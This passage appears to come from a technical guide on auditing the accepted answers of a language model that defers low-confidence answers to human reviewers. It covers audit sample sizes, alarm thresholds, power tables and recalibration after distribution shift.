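Reviewers mark every answer the system sends them, which gives the developer labels without extra work, but nobody marks the answers the system accepts. Suppose an update makes the model confuse minutes with hours and give each of these wrong answers a confidence of 0.95. The system accepts them all, so the share of errors in the reviewers' queue stays the same. A curve based on the reviewers' labels has no points above the threshold, where all the new errors are.

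Counting escalations takes little work and catches some changes. Guo and colleagues recommend an alert when the escalation rate rises more than 10% above its usual level. The alert would go off in the example with easy and hard questions, where the rate rises from 30% to 40% of all questions, a relative increase of a third, but not for the confident errors about minutes and hours. If an update raised all of the model's scores, escalations would fall, and the system would look cheaper to run while accepting more errors.

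The direct check is to label a random sample of the accepted answers. Guo and colleagues had two experts rate 500 random responses from their trial, and the experts found 2.6% unacceptable, compared with 1.8% for the previous system. That 2.6% is 13 responses, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 4.4%, so the audit was too small to show whether the new system was worse.

### What an audit of 200 accepted answers can detect

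Suppose the developer expects 5% of accepted answers to be wrong and labels 200 of them at random. The sample should contain about 10 errors, but chance alone will often produce 7 or 13. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding at least *k* errors is

$$\Pr(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{200}\binom{200}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{200-j}$$

With an error rate of *p* = 0.05, a sample of 200 has a 7.8% chance of containing at least 15 errors and a 4.4% chance of containing at least 16. A developer who will accept a false alarm in no more than one audit in 20 would therefore set the alarm at 16 errors, or 8% of the sample.

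| True error rate | Chance that the audit raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 7% | 33% |
| 8% | 54% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 11% | 93% |

The audit would probably catch a doubling of the error rate, including the rise to 11% in the first example, but it would miss a rise to 7% about two times out of three. Catching that smaller rise 80% of the time would take about 800 labels. Even if the audit finds exactly 10 errors, the 95% interval for the true error rate runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, so that result doesn't prove that the rate is still 5%.

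Small groups are harder to monitor. If the 200 labels cover four tasks equally, each task has only 50. To keep a similar false-alarm rate, the developer would have to set the alarm at 6 errors, and the audit would catch a doubling of the error rate to 10% in a single task only 38% of the time. The developer can combine several weeks of labels for each task, or label more answers where errors would do the most harm.

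### A monitoring routine

1. Label a random sample of accepted answers at regular intervals, as well as the answers that go to review. If the system answers the same question several times, sample questions instead of answers, because Dey and colleagues note that answers to one prompt often share mistakes.
2. Plot accuracy against confidence for each task and each important group. Give the sampled answers enough weight to represent all accepted answers. If the sample contains 200 of 6,000, each one counts as 30.
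3. Choose the alarm level and the response before looking at the labels. With weekly audits and a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, chance alone will set off the alarm about twice a year, so a second sample of 200 is a sensible first response.
4. If the second sample confirms the problem, compare accuracy at each confidence level within each task. If only the mix of tasks has changed, reweight the old data and choose new thresholds. If accuracy has fallen within a task, refit the scores and threshold with new labels.
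5. Refit after every change of model or prompt, before the new version starts accepting answers, even if no alarm has gone off.

How often to check the relation depends on how quickly the questions change. Guo and colleagues recalibrated weekly in their trial, and 4.8% of queries ended in an accepted answer of poor quality, just below the 5% target. In their benchmark tests, this share rose from 4.2% to 5.4% when the mix of tasks changed, to 6.8% when the questions became harder, and to 8.1% when some questions came from a new subject area.

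Refitting the threshold takes more than a few labels. Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from a hard set of exam questions to easier science questions, again with a 10% error limit. The old threshold was too strict and accepted only 29% of answers. With 25 labels from the new questions, no threshold could meet the limit with enough certainty, so the system accepted nothing. With 100 labels it accepted 56%, and with 500 it accepted 70%. Adding the old labels to the 500 new ones lowered this to 42%, so old data can reduce the share of answers accepted once there are enough new labels.

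Dey and colleagues use three separate groups of marked answers to fit a correction, decide whether to adopt it, and audit the errors that remain. Better-calibrated scores don't always lead to better review decisions, so the test before adoption should include the error rate and coverage at the threshold the system will use.
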